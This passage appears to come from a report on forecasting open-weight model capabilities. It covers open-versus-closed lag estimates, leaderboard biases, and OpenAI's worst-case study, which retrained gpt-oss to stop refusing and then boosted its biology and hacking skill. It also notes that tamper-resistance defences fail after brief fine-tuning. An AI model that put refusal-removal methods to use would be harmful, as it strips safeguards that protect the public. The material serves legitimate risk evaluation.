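The old base models might also have stopped improving because few people were still working on them, since people who fine-tune models tend to move to newer ones. An evaluator with a catalogue of each model's maker and parent could repeat the comparison using only community derivatives, and measure each one's uplift as well as its position relative to the curve.

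### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The scores of the best closed models help predict what the community will have to work with, because companies that publish weights usually reach the same scores some months later. From then on, anyone can modify a model of that ability.

Epoch AI measures the delay between closed and open-weight models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one, or 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points.

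These figures seem to conflict with the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

Most of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores at random and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, so an open model can be slightly behind and still count as level. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's increases the average lag to six months.

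The remaining month is within the uncertainty, since a gap of 7 points at 14 points a year is exactly six months. The index also changes as Epoch AI adds data. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the May figures and 161.7 in the September ones, so points in the two sets are not quite equivalent. Six months is the better figure for forecasting when an open model will probably match a closed one.

#### Newer figures

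Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 only 5 points behind Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on 1 September, with scores of 157.3 and 162.5. The lag in time was still six months, because a closed model had first passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March. The gap in points had narrowed partly because the best closed score had risen by less than a point since late April, so the narrowing overstates how quickly open models were catching up.

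The latest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared and the lag grows by a day each day until one does. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

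A lag measured on release day is therefore lower than the average lag. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that every four to six months a new open model prompts talk that the gap is closing. If each model arrives 64 days behind and the next comes five months later, the average lag is about 64 + 76 = 140 days, or 4.6 months.

The lag also depends on the skill. Two studies of hacking ability are AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table compares them with the general figures and with an Epoch AI test of furniture assembly:

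| Skill | Date in 2026 | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | January to May | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| General index | December | Raschka | 3 |
| Short hacking tasks | June | AISI | 4 |
| Long simulated attacks | June | AISI | Just under 7 |
| Hacking index | October | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September | Epoch AI | About 7 |

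Epoch AI says its general estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because leading laboratories don't always release their strongest models.

#### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's hacking tests suggest that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing, since open models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also reports a narrowing. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and reports that the time open models need to match the era's first leading closed model halves with each era. However, its figures drop from 8.5 months for reasoning models to 4.8 to 6 months for agents, a fall of 29 to 44 per cent, which is less than half, and three eras are few data points for a trend.

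Other evidence points the opposite way. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models had not matched OpenAI's o1 on the WeirdML benchmark after 11 months.

Extending a straight line can produce a misleading forecast. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted one to the shrinking lag on a popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another index from the same firm. Because the evidence is mixed, it is safer to assume a steady lag with a wide range than a shrinking one.

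### Models for one gaming card

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits in one gaming card's memory. A model compressed to 4 bits takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter. The model's working memory of the text and other overhead take up about 8.6 of the 29.8 gibibytes on a 32-gigabyte card, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters, compared with 28 billion on the previous generation's 24-gigabyte card.

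The best models within those limits were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond, but 12.4 in user votes on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Epoch AI notes that developers may tune small models more closely to benchmarks, so the longer lag could be closer to what users experience. The size limit assumes fairly short texts. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gibibytes of working memory, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters by the same arithmetic.

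Epoch AI's later scores allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters and so fits the limit, scored 145.0 on the index in April 2026. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the first closed models to pass that score, in April 2025, so the lag was about 12 months. Given the uncertainty in Qwen's score, it could be from 8 to 16 months. This is only one model, but it gives no sign that home models are catching up.

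In Mozilla's September report, the best model that runs on one server scores 10 points below the top score on another index, and the best that runs on a single graphics card scores 23 points below. The report does not convert these gaps into months.

Companies produced nearly all the models used to measure these lags, so the figures help forecast $B_t$, the base-model part of the community's score, but provide almost no information about $U_t$.

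### A forecasting procedure

A forecast with a range takes six steps:

1. Fix the question, including the test, the harness, the memory limit, the date and the rule for whose work counts.
2. For several past dates, retest the best community derivative and its base model, and record $B_t$ and $U_t$ separately.
3. Forecast the base score at the target date, with a 90 per cent range.
4. Forecast the uplift from what people achieved with earlier base models of the same age.
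5. Add the two forecasts and combine their ranges.
6. Repeat the procedure as if from several past dates, and count how often the range contained the result.

For the third step, Epoch AI's forecast of the frontier is a useful example because its range includes two kinds of uncertainty. Epoch AI refits the trend to 500 random redraws of the data to show how uncertain the trend is, then adds the usual scatter of individual models around it. For 1 January 2027, this gives a score of 170 for the next frontier model, with a 90 per cent range of 166 to 176. If open-weight models lag the frontier by six months, the best one would score about 163 on the same date. That figure needs a wider range because the lag is also uncertain.

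Suppose a base model that fits on a gaming card scores 60 on a private test today. The forecaster expects its best successor to score 70 in a year, give or take 8 points, and expects 5 points of uplift, give or take 3. The central forecast is 75. Adding the margins would give 11 points, which is too wide because both parts are unlikely to miss by that much in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is

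$$\sqrt{8^2 + 3^2} \approx 8.5$$

and the range is about 66 to 84. A stronger base model often leaves less to add, as Kahana and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B suggest. If the two errors have a correlation of −0.5 for this reason, the margin falls to 7 points.

A second forecast, based on dates, can check the first. Claude Fable 5 reached its index score in June 2026. With a lag of 6 to 16 months, which covers both estimates for home hardware, a model that runs on one gaming card would reach the same score between December 2026 and October 2027. If uplift from community work adds 2 points and home models improve by 14 points a year, the model would get there a little under two months earlier. If the two forecasts differ widely, one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

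The sixth step needs more than a few past dates. A well-calibrated 90 per cent range should miss about one result in ten, but by chance it would still miss three or more out of ten about 7 per cent of the time. Overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than independent ones, because one unexpected event can make several of them wrong.

### Early-warning signs

Some changes should prompt a new forecast before the next scheduled one:

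- **Too many models above the boundary.** Among 200 new derivatives, about four should exceed a 98 per cent curve. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, if the models are independent. The sign is stronger if they come from several makers and base models.
- **New gains on an old base model.** If the best derivative of a two-year-old model starts improving again, someone has probably found a better technique, and it may work on newer models too.
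- **A jump by closed models.** AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat them, but defenders would be unwise to assume more than a few months.
- **An announced release of weights.** Moonshot made Kimi K3 available about two weeks before the date it gave for publishing the weights. That is enough time to test the model through its paid service and revise the base-model forecast.
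- **More memory on home hardware.** The step from 24 to 32 gigabytes raised the size limit by about 12 billion parameters without any change in the models.

### The errors most likely to mislead

Saturated tests make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the best score goes from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent in successive years. The yearly gain falls from 10 points to 5, but the share of wrong answers halves each year, so by that measure progress is steady. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on every benchmark in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had stopped improving by the third of their four periods. A forecaster who extended those flat lines would have predicted almost no progress.

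Saturation also makes lags look shorter. Once open and closed models both score close to 100 per cent, the test cannot show which is ahead. The remedy is to introduce a harder test while the old one still separates models, and run both for a while so the two series can be joined.

Sudden base releases make short forecasts unreliable. The open-weight GLM-5.2 had 152.0 index points in mid-June 2026, and Kimi K3 had 157.3 a month later. The frontier's trend takes four and a half months to rise that far. A single central forecast can then be a score that hardly ever occurs. Suppose the best derivative has 65 points, and a new base model would raise the record to about 75. If such models arrive at random, on average once every five months, the chance of none in six months is

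$$e^{-6/5} \approx 0.30$$

There is a 30 per cent chance of staying near 65 and a 70 per cent chance of reaching about 75, which gives an average forecast of 72. Reporting both outcomes with their probabilities is clearer than reporting only the average.

Unobserved models are the hardest to allow for, because private, deleted, criminal and untested models can be better than any on record. If the share of models that evaluators miss stays constant, the estimated level of capability will be too low, but the estimated trend may still be right. A change in that share creates a false trend, because the best score depends on how many models are tested. If a large leaderboard closes and evaluators test far fewer derivatives the next year, the best recorded score will probably be lower even if the community's work has not changed. Comparing random samples of equal size avoids this. To allow for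 models nobody can see, the forecaster can raise the upper end of the forecast range and state how much of the increase is a guess.

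## What laboratory tests miss

Forecasts of what a community can do usually start from the scores a developer published with a base model. Those scores describe the unmodified model around its release, tested in a set-up the developer chose and on skills the developer cares about. They leave out much of what people later do with the weights.

### Tests end near release

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff retrained gpt-oss for harmful uses before its release. Casper and colleagues found no other test of this kind in the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. None of the ten reports mentions a staged release, which would show how a small group uses a model before everyone has it. Developers may run tests without reporting them, but outsiders cannot use unreported results.

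Even a published comparison goes out of date quickly. The non-profit SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 on biology, but not with Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after it finished its analysis, though both were already available when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025.

### The developer's own set-up

Developers usually test a model with its refusals in place. On one set of long biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues retrained it, it scored above their estimate of about 20 per cent for human experts. Someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model knew no biology. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often their models, as released, refused unsafe requests, which has the same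 weakness.

Prompts and tools also affect what a model can do. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for the difference between the capabilities a developer advertises and those that simple changes can bring out. They cite the work behind s1, the retrained version of Qwen2.5-32B.

Laboratory tests can also overstate what hobbyists get from a model. A laboratory may test its model at full precision, with long answers and well-made tools, while a hobbyist runs a 4-bit copy with a short output limit. The published score is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for community use, and an evaluator has to measure both models in the set-up that people have.

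### Single models, not combinations

A laboratory normally tests one model at a time, but people combine models with each other and with other software. Wallace and colleagues cite research by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on misuse that combines several models, each safe when tested alone.

Search tools can supply information that a model did not learn in training. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained a model without material on biological threats. The model could still answer questions on the subject when its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. A test without documents would have measured only what the model had learned in training.

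There are too many possible combinations to test them all. Ten fine-tunes of one base model can produce 1,013 merges of two or more, even with a single fixed recipe. A developer could still test a few common recipes, but research on this has hardly begun. Casper and colleagues found that studies of harmful modification concentrate on fine-tuning, and that nobody had yet tested whether training methods meant to resist tampering also withstand merging, quantization or pruning (removing some of the weights).

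### Role-play, personas and likeness

Developers mostly report scores for coding, mathematics, science and general knowledge, but role-play is the most common use in the best public data on what people do with open models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a model-routing service. Role-play made up about 52 per cent of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming 15 to 20 per cent.

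Heavy use for role-play is a feature of open models rather than closed ones. Across all models on OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11 per cent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November, while closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70 per cent in May to 42 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players choose open models partly because they have fewer content restrictions.

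The 52 per cent figure for role-play is a rough estimate from a program that read up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25 per cent of prompts. The prompts came from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The role-play category also includes adult content and some other creative dialogue. OpenRouter cannot see the use of models that people run at home, and the ranking of open models changes fast. Tunguz, an investor who follows OpenRouter's weekly figures, says the lead passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi around the end of 2025 and has changed several times since. Even so, the usual benchmarks would match what people do only if role-play were far less common than estimated.

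Usage rankings cannot replace tests. OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* puts two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 flash at the top, but it counts all the tokens a model handles, whatever the purpose. A model that is popular for programming can therefore rank highly for role-play.

According to the same page, users want consistent personas, natural dialogue and coherence over long sessions. A script can measure persona consistency and coherence. An evaluator could give a model 20 facts about a character, run a scripted conversation of 200 turns, and then ask one question that depends on each fact. If the parent model gets 12 right and the derivative gets 17, the uplift is 25 percentage points. Natural dialogue has to be judged by people who vote without knowing which model wrote each reply. A fine-tune such as Gemma3NPC could improve on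 both the scripted test and the blind votes but gain nothing on GSM8K or MMLU.

Laboratory tests of image models similarly miss how closely the output resembles a real person. Casper and colleagues also checked the reports for several image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Wan. None of the developers reported testing what their model could do after harmful fine-tuning.

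### Public rankings

Public votes can cover some of what laboratory tests miss, because voters can ask for anything, including role-play. The best-known ranking based on such votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of its contests between pairs of models, covering 243 models, mostly using data from January 2024 to April 2025.

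They found that the site showed some developers' models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests on its busiest day, while the highest figure for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3 per cent. A model's rating is about three times as uncertain with a tenth of the votes.

The site was also more likely to remove open models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that it had almost stopped showing without an announcement, while its official list of retired models had only 47. The table gives the share of votes and the share of models removed for each type. Developers of "fully open" models publish more than the weights.

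| Type of model | Share of all contest data | Share of models removed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 61.4% | 80% |
| Open-weight | 29.7% | 87.8% |
| Fully open | 8.9% | 89% |

A closed model was therefore 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to stay. Singh and colleagues report that 64 per cent of the silently removed models were open, but their removal rates imply about 53 per cent, which is the safer figure.

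Arena disputed much of this. It said the study had left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put open models' share at 40.9 per cent. That is close to the 38.6 per cent given by adding the open-weight and fully open shares in the table. Arena also said that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them. That explains some of the difference in exposure, and removing older or weaker open models may have been justified. But the policy doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know how good the less popular models are. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the site, so both sides had an interest in the result.

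Large developers could also test many versions privately and publish the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena replied that the advantage shrinks as new votes come in, and estimated it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

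Removal causes a further problem for anyone measuring progress over time. Arena's ratings assume that a model with strength $\pi_i$ beats one with strength $\pi_j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A model of strength 2 beats a model of strength 1 two-thirds of the time. This calculation works only if the contests stay similar, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model that left early was never tested on the newer mix. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with four models in which the tasks changed halfway through, and removing one model at that point changed the final ranking.

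Their evidence is mostly about open models from companies and research institutes, so it bears only indirectly on hobbyists, who are affected more by Arena's current rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the ranking includes only "first-party foundation models", which appears to exclude community fine-tunes and merges. The rules do address some of the criticism, since Arena now publishes a list of retired models and says that sampling is typically uniform, but most community derivatives still get no votes.

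### A laboratory's estimate of the worst case

OpenAI's gpt-oss study is the main attempt to find out before a model's release what outsiders could later do with it. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing time that could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They then acted as that team, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

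The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, and trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line and a browser.

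Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its own rules at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 overall, so the team concluded that it did not reach High either.

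They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the retrained model was generally the strongest, but not by much. In SecureBio's tests, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

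Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

### Whether the estimate limits what outsiders can do

The argument for treating this result as a ceiling is that OpenAI had better methods, more data and more computing power than almost anyone who would download the model. If its staff could not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level, a hobbyist with one graphics card probably couldn't either. Wallace and colleagues also tried several methods in cybersecurity that needed fewer resources, such as imitating a stronger model's solutions and choosing the best of several next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

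This is good evidence about what most people could have done in the months after the release. But a search for a model's best performance can only show that the model is at least that good, because a method nobody tried might do better. OpenAI made a few attempts, while thousands of people can make their own. If each of 1,000 independent attempts had a 0.1 per cent chance of beating OpenAI's result, the chance that at least one would succeed, which is all it takes, is

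$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Outside attempts are not independent, since people copy one another, so the real figure would be lower.

The most serious objection is that techniques developed after a test can make the same weights more capable, as forum methods applied to old models have shown. The cybersecurity result is especially vulnerable to this objection. Wallace and colleagues report that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early, and better agent programs could compensate for some of these. Imitating a forerunner of o3 did not help in 2025, but stronger models are now available to imitate.

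Better data could also raise the result. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete, and their tools as basic. They did not restore the documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They also point out that several models working together might do better than one. Someone with specialist data, or a newer model to direct the old one, would have advantages that OpenAI's staff did not.

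The study also covers only two areas. OpenAI's rules track a third, self-improvement, which Wallace and colleagues left out because they judged the model to be far from the High level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. They also did not test fraud, persuasion, or the role-play and likeness work that attracts many community makers, so their result puts no upper bound on gains in those areas.

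Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated the worst those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This apparent flaw therefore supports their conclusion that gpt-oss added little. However, judging each release only by its added risk can miss a gradual increase. If five releases in a row each add 3 points, each looks harmless beside the one before, but together they add 15. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

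Outsiders can't fully check the result because OpenAI kept the retrained weights private and published few details of the method. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means the developer's own test informed the decision to release. SecureBio's tests are a partial check on the biology scores. A government institute could go further by repeating the retraining.

The study gives a useful estimate for one model in two areas, using the methods of mid-2025, but it does not set a ceiling for open-weight models in general. By April 2026, an open model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card had reached about the same level on Epoch AI's general index as o3, the study's upper comparison.

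#### Leaving knowledge out

Results so far are mixed on whether removing dangerous material before training makes the ceiling firmer. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous topics, and suggest that the effect depends on how the filtering is done.

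Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a model that works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Its developers had left data on a broad class of viruses out of its training. Inexpensive fine-tuning restored part of the missing ability in some tests and had little effect in others. The model's internal activity also contained some useful information before any fine-tuning. The model's low scores at release were therefore not permanent, but the experiments measured narrow prediction tasks and did not show that anyone could produce a dangerous virus.

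Training a model to resist later changes has been less successful. Casper and colleagues report that when outside researchers test such defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even a defence that withstood thousands of steps might not be enough, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Who tests after release

Several kinds of organisation tested open models in 2026, but none appears to publish regular retests of old base models together with their newest derivatives. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on the hacking ability of leading models, while security companies focus on uncensored models and criminal services. University studies, such as the one by Kahana and colleagues, stop once the paper is published, and Hugging Face now only collects other people's scores.

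The law does little to address what laboratory tests miss. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover people who modify a model as well as those who train one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the threshold for modifiers, a third of the original training compute, as an indicative test of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

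Many modifiers don't know how much compute the developer used. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who cannot find out or estimate this amount should use a fixed figure of a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

These thresholds are high. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens takes about $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, 500,000 times less than the threshold. A modifier would need to train on about 700 billion tokens to reach even the fixed figure for ordinary models.

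A modifier who did cross the threshold would mainly have to document the change. According to the European Commission, a provider's basic duties are to give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself, and exempts free and open-source models from some of these duties. It requires only providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them for dangerous abilities.

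Compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Removing refusals from gpt-oss can raise its biology score from zero to a high one, using a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The threshold may sensibly spare small makers from paperwork, but regulators cannot use it to determine which derivatives need testing.

### A schedule for retesting

Retests should be frequent at first, when people are most active, and then continue for as long as the model matters. The following schedule is a proposal, with intervals that an evaluator should adjust after seeing how often the scores change:

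| Time | What to test |
|---|---|
| Release | The developer's model with and without refusals, and a worst-case fine-tune |
| Six weeks | The original and the strongest early derivatives |
| Six months | The original with current tools, and the best fine-tunes and merges |
| Each anniversary | The same, plus derivatives drawn at random from the past year |
| Within a month of a warning sign | The original and its best derivatives, on the skills affected |

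The six-week test is based on Hugging Face's figure for how long people typically engage with an open model. With yearly tests alone, evaluators would find a new gain six months late on average, which is about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. Evaluators should therefore also retest when they see the warning signs that prompt a new forecast, when a much stronger model to learn from becomes available, or when a new agent program works with old weights.

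Testing small models takes little compute. At the speeds used earlier, running 2,000 questions through a model with seven or eight billion parameters takes about nine GPU-hours. Testing the original and ten derivatives takes just under 100 GPU-hours, so six rounds over three years would take less than 600. Worst-case fine-tuning takes much more compute, and a government institute could repeat it every year or two for a few of the most capable models.

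Each retest should include three scores so the evaluator can tell where a gain came from. Suppose the original model scores 40 with the original harness and 48 with current tools and prompts, and its best derivative scores 57 with the same tools and prompts. The better tools and prompts added 8 points, and the changes to the weights added 9. Before interpreting the other two scores, the evaluator should check that the score of 40 matches the one from release.

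Retesting can stop when a newer open model that runs on the same hardware clearly beats the old model's best derivative on every skill of interest, since anyone who wanted those skills would switch. It may need to continue after the newer model wins on benchmarks if the old model has a large collection of adapters, as older versions of Stable Diffusion do, because those adapters would have to be retrained to work with the newer model.
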